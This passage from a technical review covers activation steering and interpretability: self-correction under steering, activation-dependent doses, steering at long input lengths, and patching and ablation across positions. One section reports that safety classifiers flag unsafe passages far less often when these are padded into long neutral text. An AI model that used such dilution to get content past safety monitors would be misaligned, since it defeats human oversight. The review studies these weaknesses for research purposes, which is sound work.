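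To test whether self-correction is a response to the steering vector or just to the off-topic text, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections improved the answer. With steering on, the model corrected itself on the same questions in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections improved the answer. The text alone is therefore enough to cause self-correction, and the vector makes it rarer and less successful.

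The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. For 447 successful restarts, the team compared the relevance of three continuations, all written under steering. The continuation scored 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic opening that the model had written without steering. The text that had followed the real restarts scored 54.5. The on-topic opening therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and the team suggests the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that resist the vector.

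Selection could explain part of the difference too. The 447 restarts were included because the answer had improved, while the other continuations were fresh attempts that could fail. A fairer test would generate new continuations from the point of each restart, successful or not. The team also used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of words the model has already written. As an off-topic answer gets longer, this penalty pushes the model away from the steered topic's vocabulary, which may have helped some answers recover.

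### Doses that depend on the activation

A fixed dose pushes every token equally, including those that already show the desired behaviour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two methods that first check the token's activation. They trained a linear classifier to separate, for example, honest from dishonest responses. It provides a direction u of length 1 and a boundary m. If a token's projection h · u is above m, both methods leave the token alone. If it is below m, they change it as follows:

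- target method: h′ = h + (s − h · u) u, which moves the projection to a fixed value s
- mirror method: h′ = h + 2α(m − h · u) u, which moves the projection across the boundary, further for tokens that started further below it

Suppose the boundary is 0, the target is 5, the mirror method uses α = 1 and a fixed dose adds 4.

| Projection before the edit | Fixed dose | Target method | Mirror method |
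|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

If the model's own honest text keeps later activations above the boundary, the edits stop. Each edit can be large. For honesty, the team used the mirror method with α = 4, which moves a token that is 1 below the boundary to 7 above it. The target lay 36 standard deviations above the average honest response, though whole-response averages vary less than single tokens.

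In the main tests, Llama-3.3-70B received a system prompt that told it to hide a mistake or to be dismissive towards a distressed user. With the dishonest prompt and no steering, it scored 24 out of 100 for honesty, compared with 93 with an honest prompt. Steering all tokens raised the score to 75 with the fixed dose, 77 with the target method and 62 with the mirror method. Steering only the response raised it to 38–42, although the edit stayed available throughout the answer. The unedited system prompt remained in the cache, where every new token could attend to it. Compassion scores dropped less between steering all tokens and steering only the response, from 71–78 to 62.

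Herbster and colleagues then followed conversations over 5 turns for honesty and 10 turns for compassion. All three methods sustained the desired behaviour. With the fixed dose, coherence declined over the compassion conversations, and the model repeated itself most in both tests. It repeated itself least with the mirror method, but that method was also the least effective in the single-turn tests, so its advantage may partly come from weaker steering. Weaker steering doesn't explain the target method's result for honesty, where it produced less repetition than the fixed dose despite scoring slightly higher in the single-turn test.

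Steering toward compassion changed answer length, but steering toward honesty did not. With a fixed dose of 4 or more, compassionate answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, and some would probably have run longer without the 1,024-token cap. The ten-turn test used a dose of only 2. The other two methods produced answers no longer than those the model gave with a compassionate prompt. A developer who tunes a fixed dose on short, capped answers could easily miss this growth.

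A method that checks the activation before editing it can still change unrelated text. Under honesty steering, the target method lowered Llama's performance on ordinary tasks, because many neutral tokens lay near or below the boundary. A long transcript of code and logs might contain many such tokens, and the method would then edit most of the context.

### Why some effects hold and others weaken

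Differences between models are not the main reason the results differ. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke away from an irrelevant topic it was steered toward, but honesty and compassion steering worked on the same model for 5 to 10 turns. Vitenko transferred the vector against doubt to Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters and tuned α for each one, and the vector shortened answers by 30% to 35%. So large models don't resist steering in general. The smaller models' lower restart rates could be due to size, family or training, which McKenzie and colleagues could not separate.

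The behaviour probably matters more, because it determines how the model responds to its own steered text. An answer about body positions clashes with the question about probability that is still in the context, while a solution without any "Wait" doesn't clash with anything. The experiment with unsteered continuations supports this explanation for off-topic text. An equivalent test for doubt would be to let an unsteered model continue from the first half of a steered answer and count how often the doubts return.

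The evidence is most direct for dose, because several of these teams varied it while keeping the vector and the schedule the same. Self-correction peaked at intermediate doses, and strong doses led to repetition or very long answers. In the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 39% of answers to competition problems reached the token limit when α was raised from 1.5 to 2.

The effect of edit frequency is still untested. Vitenko's edits touched 3% to 5% of tokens and left almost no trace in the cache, but effects could still accumulate when a vector acts on every token. The methods of Herbster and colleagues produce less repetition than a fixed dose, but they both edit fewer tokens and change the size of each edit, so either difference could be the cause. A direct test would compare adding the same vector at every token, at every tenth token and at every paragraph break. It would adjust the doses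 so that the behaviour is equally common at the start, and replay the same text with and without the edits.

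## Experiments that vary the length of the input

The long outputs in the previous experiments mostly followed short prompts, whereas coding agents have long histories and short outputs. Very few researchers have tested whether steering works in that setting, which requires keeping the vector and dose fixed, adding text before the question, and measuring both the steered behaviour and ordinary skills at each length.

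### Quotation marks at 1,000 to 16,000 tokens

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a retrieval task from RULER, a benchmark for long contexts. The model reads a long stretch of filler with a fact hidden in it, then has to give the fact in answer to a question at the end. At the same time, they steered the model toward putting its whole answer in double quotation marks. They computed the steering vectors as the average difference between activations with and without an instruction to use the quotation marks.

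The team compared three methods:

- Query steering, which Torop and colleagues had developed, adds a vector to the queries of every head.
- Attention-input steering adds a vector to the input of the attention heads, which changes their queries, keys and values together.
- SKOP, the team's own method, is query steering with part of the vector removed in some heads.

| | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
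| **Answers in quotation marks (%)** | | | | | |
| SKOP | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |
| Query steering | 88.5 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Attention-input steering | 89.6 | 83.2 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 65.8 |
| **Facts retrieved (%)** | | | | | |
| No steering | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| SKOP | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
| Query steering | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
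| Attention-input steering | 98.3 | 91.2 | 79.9 | 68.2 | 55.7 |

Testing query steering only at 1,000 tokens would overstate how well it works at 16,000. At 1,000 tokens, it put the answer in quotation marks in 88.5% of cases and lowered retrieval accuracy by half a point. At 16,000 tokens, it succeeded in 36.4% of cases and lowered accuracy by 25 points. These two measures imply that the share of answers that were both correct and in quotation marks was at least 88% at 1,000 tokens and at most 36.4% at 16,000. With SKOP, that share was at least 59.8% at 16,000 tokens.

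Attention-input steering kept more of its effect than query steering. This is consistent with how attention is computed if the edit covers every token, because attention-input steering also shifts the values. It also damaged retrieval more, but that may simply be because the steering was stronger. On short maths problems, where the team chose the strengths that gave the largest steering effect, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 10.2% with attention-input steering and to 22.5% with query steering.

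The table has no row for how often the unsteered model uses quotation marks. If thousands of tokens of unquoted text make an opening quotation mark less likely, compliance could fall even if the vector stayed as strong as before, as in the Bayesian model.

This can't be the whole explanation, because such a change in the starting point should lower the log odds by about the same amount for all three methods. They fell by 2.6 with query steering, 1.5 with attention-input steering and 0.8 with SKOP. Unless SKOP's effect grew with length, most of the decline in query steering must come from the vector losing its effect. With query steering, the log odds fell by an average of about 0.65 per doubling of the context. At that rate, compliance would be about 13% at 64,000 tokens, but five data points from one task are a weak basis for extrapolation.

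### How SKOP limits the rerouting

SKOP stands for Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections. Luo and colleagues first tried to stop query steering from rerouting any attention at all, by removing the directions along which keys vary most. Removing directions that covered only 20% of the variance already eliminated most of the steering effect. This makes sense, because query steering can act only through rerouting. They therefore block only the rerouting that takes attention from the few tokens a head relies on and gives it to the rest:

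1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples of maths, instructions, everyday physics and reading comprehension. For each head and each generated token, find the smallest set of tokens that holds 80% of the attention. These are the focus tokens, and all others are tail tokens.
2. Take pairs of one focus token and one tail token, and compute the difference between their keys, Δk. Adding a vector r to the query at dose α changes the gap between the two scores by α · (r · Δk) / √d.
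3. Average Δk Δkᵀ over many pairs to get a matrix Σ for each head. The expected squared change in the gap is then α² · rᵀΣr / d. Find the smallest set of directions (eigenvectors of Σ) that accounts for 90% of the matrix's total.
4. Project these directions out of the steering vector: r′ = r − UUᵀr, where the columns of U are the directions.
5. Rank the heads by rᵀΣr / ‖r‖², which measures how strongly a vector of standard length would disturb the gaps. Use r′ in the top 20% of heads and the original r in the others.

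Suppose the keys have two coordinates, and focus tokens exceed tail tokens on average by 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Ignoring √d, adding r = (−0.5, 4) to the query lowers the focus tokens' average lead in attention score by 1. In the earlier example, a drop of this size reduced the key token's attention by 63% at 16,000 tokens. Projecting out the first coordinate gives r′ = (0, 4), which leaves the average lead unchanged. Adding r′ can still move attention between focus tokens whose second coordinates differ, and Luo and colleagues suspect that this accounts for most of the remaining steering effect.

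To check that the projection removes the harmful part and doesn't just make the vector shorter, they split a truthfulness vector into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes. They applied each part by itself in the riskiest 20% of heads, with no steering elsewhere, on short prompts:

| Vector in the riskiest heads | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on ordinary tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
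| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 |

The kept part produces 88% of the gain in truthfulness but only 21% of the loss in accuracy. Scaling up the removed part can also steer the model, but with a far greater loss of accuracy.

The damage is easy to recognise in individual answers. On 100 maths problems, query steering with a vector for power-seeking made the model claim in 11 answers that the problem lacked information it actually contained. In one, the model said the price of a pizza was missing, although the question gives it in the first sentence. With SKOP, the model made this mistake once and its accuracy was 70% instead of 53%, while its answers were almost as power-seeking. These problems are only a few sentences long. In a 16,000-token context,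 the number the model needs competes with far more tail tokens.

SKOP's success at 16,000 tokens is a little surprising, because its calibration contexts averaged about 250 tokens. Apparently the directions that separate important keys from unimportant ones stay similar enough at that length for the projection to help. They may still change somewhat, since SKOP lost 13 points of compliance between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens and retrieved 9.6 points fewer facts than the unsteered model. The unprojected vectors in the other 80% of heads could also explain these losses. Recalibrating on long texts would be an easy way to test these explanations.

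Removing part of the vector made the target behaviour more common from 4,000 tokens upwards, and the reason is also unclear. The full vector may spread attention over more unrelated text as the context grows, so that the head's output no longer favours quotation marks. The team measured the loss of attention to focus tokens on short prompts but not in the retrieval task.

The long-input test covers only one model, one formatting rule and the simplest retrieval tasks in RULER, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their description of the test omits the dose and the edited positions, and the results have no error bars. The formatting rule, which concerns quotation marks, mainly affects the start and end of a short answer, so a trait such as honesty might hold up better or worse on long inputs.

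The test also leaves out residual-stream steering, the most common kind. Cheng and colleagues tested a refusal vector whose effect in short prompts hardly depended on changes to the attention weights. A vector like that may not fade as query steering does, but it could still harm retrieval, because it changes the queries and keys whether or not the target behaviour depends on them. Attention-input steering, which is closer to residual-stream steering, weakened less than query steering and did more damage.

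### Side effects up to 32,000 tokens

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested residual-stream edits at longer lengths in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for the side effects of steering. Most of its tests use short prompts, but one uses 180 multiple-choice questions from LongBench v2, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The team applied five methods, three that add a vector and two that project a direction out, to Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. They targeted refusal, two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of bias and, in the two largest models, moral judgement.

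Across these 110 combinations of model, method and target, accuracy changed by at most 6.1 points, or 11 questions. Llama had both the largest gain and the largest loss, each 6.1 points. The average change per model was between −0.8 and +0.9 points.

The models had very little accuracy to lose, so these numbers can't be fairly compared with the much larger losses of 25 to 42 points in retrieval that Luo and colleagues' two unprojected methods showed at 16,000 tokens. LongBench v2 questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and without steering Llama and the smallest Qwen model scored 26.1%. A vector that made Llama ignore the document would lower its score by about one point. Only Qwen 2.5 7B, at 36.1%, was well above chance. Its largest loss was 3.3 points, which is mild evidence that steering did it little harm.

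Siu and colleagues also used gentler doses than Luo and colleagues. They discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary short instructions by more than an average KL divergence of 0.1. Luo and colleagues applied their vectors in every layer, and in their short-prompt tests they chose the dose with the strongest steering effect, regardless of its effect on accuracy. When a multiple-choice question is scored by the probabilities of the answer letters, the model also writes no text, so errors cannot build up as it writes.

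Small side effects could mean that the models tolerate steering well in long contexts, or that the edits no longer have any effect there. Siu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that long documents may differ so much from the text used to extract the directions that the directions no longer apply well. Projection methods, for example, would have almost nothing to remove if the tokens of a long report contained almost none of the refusal direction.

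The two explanations predict different results for the target behaviour, which the team measured only on short prompts. One test is to place the same 32,000 tokens before a request the model normally refuses and check whether the edit against refusal still makes it answer. If it does, and accuracy on questions about the document hasn't changed, the model tolerates the edit. If the model refuses as usual, a developer can't learn anything from the small change in accuracy about the dose needed to restore the effect. That dose would probably be higher and have side effects of its own.

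Compliance and retrieval fell together under query steering, so a vector that has lost much of its intended effect can still impair retrieval. Testing only the target behaviour could miss an edit that is still active. Comparing the next-token probabilities with and without steering on the same long text would detect any effect, intended or not. If the probabilities barely change, the edit has little influence on that text, but if they change a lot and the answers stay correct, the model is robust to the edit.

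### Separating dilution from length

The filler that Luo and colleagues added made the input longer and the hidden fact a smaller share of it. Either change could have made retrieval more fragile. Length alone might do so because the model saw few examples of such distant positions in training.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separates the effect of input length from the effect of diluting the unsafe text. It tests, but does not steer, safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Chen et al. took passages that a classifier should flag and extended them into inputs of 256 to 32,768 words, either by surrounding the passage with neutral text from Wikipedia (the padding condition) or by repeating it (the repetition condition).

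The softmax formula shows why the second condition works as a control. If p relevant tokens in a context of n tokens all have a lead of g over the others, their share of the attention is

share = p · e^g / (p · e^g + n − p)

Padding lowers the share because it increases n but not p, while repetition increases both and keeps the share from falling. Performance should therefore drop only with padding if the problem is dilution, but in both conditions if long inputs are a problem in themselves.

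On average, the classifiers flagged the passages less often in both conditions, but the drop was much larger with padding:

| | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Repetition | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

In the six classifiers whose attention the team measured, the attention weight on the passage from the token where the classifier makes its decision fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 with padding. With repetition, this weight was higher at 32,768 words than at 256. The gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank with padding, and it mostly stayed stable or grew slightly with repetition.

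The input grew 128-fold, so if attention had been spread evenly, the share going to a passage of fixed length would have fallen 128-fold. The classifiers evidently kept giving the relevant passage more than an even share. The 5% of heads that attended to it most provided 28% to 52% of all the attention it received.

Two interventions support the causal claim. Removing everything except the passage raised the share of passages flagged from 47.8% to 70.2%, whereas keeping an equal amount of random padding instead lowered it to 24.0%. The improvement therefore came from the passage making up more of the input, not from the input being shorter. Chen and colleagues also multiplied attention to the passage by 8 in a selected 5% of heads, which raised the share flagged by 6.4 percentage points. The same change in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. Attention in these heads therefore affects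 flagging, but restoring it there reverses only part of the drop caused by padding.

The 17.9-point drop is a rough estimate of the effect of length. Repeating the passage may hide some of the harm from length, because each copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the passage, and repeated evidence adds up in the Bayesian model. But the team mentions context-window limits as a possible cause of the drop, and a model built for long inputs might not have that problem. The lengths are also measured in words, and 32,768 English words usually come to more than 40,000 tokens.

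The same control would suit the quotation-mark experiment. If a researcher repeated the hidden fact throughout the filler and steered retrieval stayed near 100% at 16,000 tokens, dilution would explain the loss. To test the steering effect itself, the researcher would hold constant the share of the context that carries the edit. Comparing edits to every token with edits to the output alone, at several input lengths, would show how much of the decline comes from diluting the edit.

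### Residual-stream steering over 20 turns

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered the residual stream of Qwen3-8B throughout 20-turn conversations. Its method, CCS, searches for directions along which activations vary a lot with the target concept and little with other concepts. The resulting vector is meant to carry less of the topic and style that happened to accompany the concept in the training examples.

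The team tuned every steering method on the first turn and then continued with a fixed series of follow-up questions. A judge model counted the replies that expressed the concept and were also fluent:

| Method | First turn | Twentieth turn |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| Linear-AcT, the best of the other steering methods | 52% | 37% |
| Adding a difference-of-means vector | 36% | 10% |
| Written system prompt | 91% | 71% |

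The steering didn't fade as the quotation marks did. With CCS, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline came from less fluent text. The difference-of-means vector ended in loops of repeated words. A steering strength that was right for the first turn had apparently become too strong by the twentieth, as the Bayesian formula would lead one to expect, since every steered reply adds another example of the behaviour. With the written instruction, replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept.

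Most of the text added in these conversations was the model's own steered writing, so they don't isolate the effect of input length. Replacing the earlier replies with unsteered ones of the same length would remove the extra examples of steered writing and leave only the longer context. The conversations were also fairly short, since 20 replies limited to 300 tokens each come to at most 6,000 tokens.

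*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steering also improved Mamba, which is not a transformer, on benchmarks that include the long-input tests RULER and LongBench v2. But Mamba, like the recurrent layers in Qwen 3.5, has no attention weights to dilute or reroute, so the result is weak evidence of how a transformer would respond.

Published tests of steering transformers on long inputs appear to stop at 32,000 tokens, about half the average final context of the Claude Code sessions used in *TraceDance*. None seems to have measured how a residual-stream vector's effect on its target behaviour changes when only neutral text is added to the input, except for the coin-toss experiment of Li and colleagues, which added a neutral passage of 26 tokens.

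## Ablation and patching across positions and lengths

A researcher can add a steering vector to a prompt of any length without changing the method. Patching is harder to extend because it copies activations from one run into another, and each copied activation needs a matching token in the other run. Ablation needs no second prompt, but its result depends on how many tokens it covers and what replaces the removed activations. Patching and ablation results from 20-token prompts may not hold for 20,000-token prompts.

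### Matching tokens between runs

Patching by token index can pair unrelated words when two prompts differ in length. If every word is one token, the third token is "lasted" in "The war lasted from" but "Plague" in "The Black Plague lasted from". Patching the third token would replace a verb's activation with one from part of a name, and every later token would be off by one. Averaging scores by index over many prompts has the same problem, because the score for token 3 mixes verbs, names and other words. In agent transcripts, two runs that open different files can be misaligned by hundreds of tokens after a single tool call.

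Most patching studies choose models or prompts that avoid misaligned token positions. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, picked a version of Qwen3-4B partly because it answers without a block of reasoning, which would have shifted later tokens. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, patched people's free-form descriptions of emotional events, but only at the last token, which every prompt has. A patch there can transfer only information that attention has already moved to that token.

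Another way is to keep the text fixed and change the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between a model and its fine-tuned version while both processed the same text, so every token had an exact counterpart regardless of the text's length. The same method would work for a long agent transcript run with and without a steering vector.

A mismatch doesn't always make a patch fail visibly. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), the code for one model, StableLM-2, copied activations from the wrong point in the residual stream, so the patch at every layer already contained most of the finished answer. The team recognised the error because recovery was above 1 and about equal at all layers. A mismatch of a few tokens could produce a more believable pattern.

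### Position-aware circuit discovery

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. Automatic methods look for circuits by scoring each connection, or edge, and usually add up an edge's scores over all tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this sum can mislead in two ways.

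Scores with opposite signs can cancel when summed across tokens. An edge that scores +100 at one token and −95 at another totals 5, and ranks below an edge that scores 6 at a single token. Small scores can also add up to a large total. An edge that scores 3 at each of 50 tokens totals 150 and outranks one that scores 100 at the only token where it matters. With 1,000 tokens it would total 3,000, so this second error is likely to get worse as prompts grow.

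Both errors were common in GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences where one of two named people gives the other a drink and the model has to name the recipient. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different subset of the data changed only 3.9%. Allowing small scores to pile up changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a different subset.

The team's method, PEAP, gives every edge a separate score at every token. For an edge between two components at the same token, it uses an existing approximation:

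score = (sender's output in the other run − its output in this run) · gradient at the receiver

The gradient measures how much the final result, such as a logit difference, would change with a small change in the receiver's input. This avoids running the whole model again for every edge. For an edge between tokens, from token j to a later token i, PEAP works through the attention head:

1. Replace one ingredient of the head's computation, either the key or the value at token j or the query at token i, with its counterpart from the other run.
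2. Recompute the head's output at token i, including the softmax.
3. Multiply the change in that output by the gradient there.

The score for a replaced value therefore captures the value path, and the scores for replaced keys and queries capture the score path.

To compare prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each one into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", so "War" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. The method adds up the scores of all edges between two spans, averages these totals over the prompts, and builds a circuit of spans. To test the circuit on a prompt, it expands each span back into its tokens.

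The team had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, define the spans and apply them. This worked better when Claude also received a list of the tokens that most affected the studied model's output. In prompts that give a start year and ask for a later end year, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span without the list, but separated the first two digits from the last two when it had the list. Spans defined with the list led to circuits about as good as those from spans that people had defined.

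Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B. Position-aware circuits matched the full model's answers with far fewer edges than position-blind ones, and with orders of magnitude fewer on the year task. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a position-blind circuit can't include an edge at one token without including it at every token.

The method would be hard to apply to long transcripts. It requires all prompts to contain the same spans in the same order, but an agent may search before editing in one transcript and edit before searching in another. Scores within a span are still summed with their signs, so both errors could recur inside a span that holds a 5,000-token file. But some grouping is unavoidable, because a head can connect 595 pairs of tokens in a 34-token prompt and 1.8 billion in a 60,000-token prompt.

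### Effects spread over many tokens

Scoring every token separately can also miss a cause that is spread across many tokens. Suppose that patching a layer at k tokens together has an effect of 1, and that each token contributes 1/k. A researcher who patches one token at a time and reports only those with an effect of at least 0.05 will report none of them if k is greater than 20.

| Tokens that share the effect (k) | Effect of each | Tokens reported | Effect of patching all k |
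|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |
| 34 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

Above 20 tokens, the search finds nothing, although the total effect is unchanged. Lowering the threshold helps only if the measurements are precise enough. If the effect varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over N pairs has a standard error of 0.3/√N. For a per-token effect of 1/k to be at least two standard errors above zero, N must be at least (0.6 · k)², which is 36 pairs for 10 tokens and 360,000 for 1,000.

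Token contributions aren't always additive. Corrupting a single token has no effect if any one of the k tokens is enough for the behaviour, and restoring only one has no effect if all k are necessary.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of patching a single token depended on how many new rows the model had to label. TabPFN is a transformer for tables, which reads rows with known labels and predicts the labels of new rows. With one new row, patching that row's label token gave 100% recovery, and patching any of the other 264 tokens did almost nothing. With 64 new rows, patching any one of the 328 tokens gave no meaningful recovery.

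Gupta and colleagues conclude that the computation can't be localised by position when the score is an average over many rows. Averaging alone may explain this result. If each row's prediction still depends on its own label token, patching one of those tokens can move an average over 64 rows by only about 1/64 of the full effect. Scoring each row separately, or patching all 64 label tokens at once, would show whether the computation had spread across positions.

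Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term, and patched activations between 160 pairs of 34-token prompts. At the last token, the attention outputs of layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 had the largest effects. Layer 18's attention output didn't stand out at any single token, but it ranked among the top four when they patched each layer at all 34 tokens together. The feedforward blocks of layers 8 to 11 also stood out in that test, although they had little effect at the last token.

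The team's explanation for layer 18 is that several contributions, each too small to notice, add up. Comparing the sum of the single-token effects with the joint effect would test this. If the joint effect is much larger, the tokens interact, and a one-token search would miss part of the cause however precise it was.

Joint patching can also produce false positives. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the first layer at all tokens, the scores were very high only because the patch copied the other prompt's text into the run, so they excluded that layer. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of language models that take audio input, patching the answer token shifted the output as expected in both directions, but patching the full sequence at the same layer sometimes shifted it the opposite way.

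The best tokens to intervene on can also change with depth. In both models in *Represented but misread*, the tokens after the text carried the difference between the two checkpoints from layer 14 onwards. In lower layers, exchanging the instruction before the text alone often transferred a third to a half of this difference, and in one model exchanging all tokens had the clearest effect. Searching only the last few tokens would have missed these lower-layer effects.

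### Several routes to one fact

A cause can also be hard to find because the model has a substitute for it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the activations at the name and still get the right answer, in this case "German". On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

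Next they removed as many of the earlier layers as possible. At the name's tokens, each kept layer received its input from the previous kept layer, and the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. The remaining layers form a minimal path to the answer. In Llama, 33% of these paths skipped at least one layer, and in Qwen 79% did. "Non-contiguous" in the title refers to these skipped layers rather than to scattered tokens, since all the edits were at the name.

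When the search could also use later layers, it found a different working path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer, averaging 9.5 layers instead of 5.9 in Llama. So a layer may be part of the usual path even if ablating it leaves the answer intact. Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths only by intervening, and they caution that the model may never use them in a normal run.

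Each of their prompts is a single short sentence. A long document might add another kind of redundancy by stating a fact several times. Corrupting one mention would then have little effect, even if the model normally relies on it.

A null result from patching single layers is similarly ambiguous. In Llama 2 13B, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* found an average effect of about zero at every depth. The paper does not conclude that the computation is spread over many components, because the test could also have missed a local cause. Patching several consecutive layers at once would help distinguish these explanations.

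### More examples and larger sums

Adding examples to a prompt changes its content as well as its length, and either change may affect the circuit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tracks one circuit in prompts with 0 to 10 examples. Each example is a row of three arbitrary words in which the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB), and the model has to complete a new row. Earlier researchers had found three groups of heads for this task: one turns the words into abstract variables, one applies the rule to them, and one retrieves the actual word.

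Wessel measured a head's effect by copying its output between prompts with different rules or different answers and recording the change in logit difference. The table shows one prominent rule-applying head per model.

| Examples | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2.73 | 2.55 | 3.51 |
| 4 | 5.78 | 4.60 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 9.02 | 6.39 | 1.67 |

For one of the two rules, the effect of Gemma's head grew eightfold. In Gemma and Llama, mostly the same heads had the largest effects at every number of examples. The ranking of the top heads changed more in Qwen, where the strongest rule-applying head had less effect with 10 examples than with one, while other heads had more.

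A fixed threshold would also be misleading here. With a cut-off of 1, Gemma has one rule-applying head after one example and at least five after ten, although four of the top five heads are the same in both cases. A higher raw score also doesn't mean that a head contributes a larger share of the effect. Gemma's accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17% to 99%, so the total logit difference between the two answers probably grew too. Dividing each score by that total, as in the recovery formula, would show whether a head's share had grown.

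Wessel then patched between prompts of different lengths by matching tokens by their roles instead of their numbers. The last word of the new row, for example, exists in every prompt. Copying the outputs of all three groups of heads from a 10-example prompt into a 1-example prompt raised Gemma's accuracy on the ABA rule from 17% to 88%. When the prompt had no examples, patching 16 heads from the second and third groups raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads had no such effect. The first group could not be patched in that case because it acts on the third word of each example.

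Steering can depend on this circuit too. A vector built from the heads' average outputs on 10-example prompts raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also zeroed the retrieval heads, accuracy was only 13%. A steering vector may therefore fail in a long context because a later component has stopped working there, even if the vector is just as strong. The study didn't test this, since its prompts had at most about 65 tokens.

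Ablation results also change with the number of examples in the prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) zeroed 3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, either induction heads or random ones. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, removing induction heads lowered accuracy by 3.2 points with no examples, 7.9 with five and 10.8 with ten. Removing random heads lowered it by 3.6, 1.4 and 1.0 points. A test without examples would have suggested that induction heads were no more important than any others. On the hate-speech task ETHOS, however, removing random heads did more damage at every number of examples tested.

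In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems in which each number had one to eight digits, making 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun scored how much every edge contributed to the answer, then compared the edge rankings across combinations. The 64 circuits fell into about five families, including one for numbers of equal length and separate ones for a longer first or second number. Swapping the two lengths could change accuracy by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

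The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. A minimum correlation of 0.4 gives one family, and a minimum near 1 gives 64. But a map of the circuits drawn without any threshold showed the same groups. Sun's scoring method is a more serious concern because it gave each edge one score for the whole prompt. By Haklay and colleagues' argument, some differences between families could come from scores cancelling or adding up over different numbers of digits.

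### Removing retrieval heads

Researchers have tested ablation at far greater lengths than patching, mainly on heads that find facts in distant text. Wu, Wang and colleagues named these retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They hid a sentence in irrelevant text, asked the models about it, and counted how often each head attended most to the token the model was copying. The texts had 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the sentence at 10 depths. In every model, 3% to 6% of heads did this for more than a tenth of the copied tokens.

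Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on this test below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. Wu and colleagues saw models recover part of the sentence when only the strongest retrieval heads were masked, and make up an answer when more were masked. When models made up answers, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

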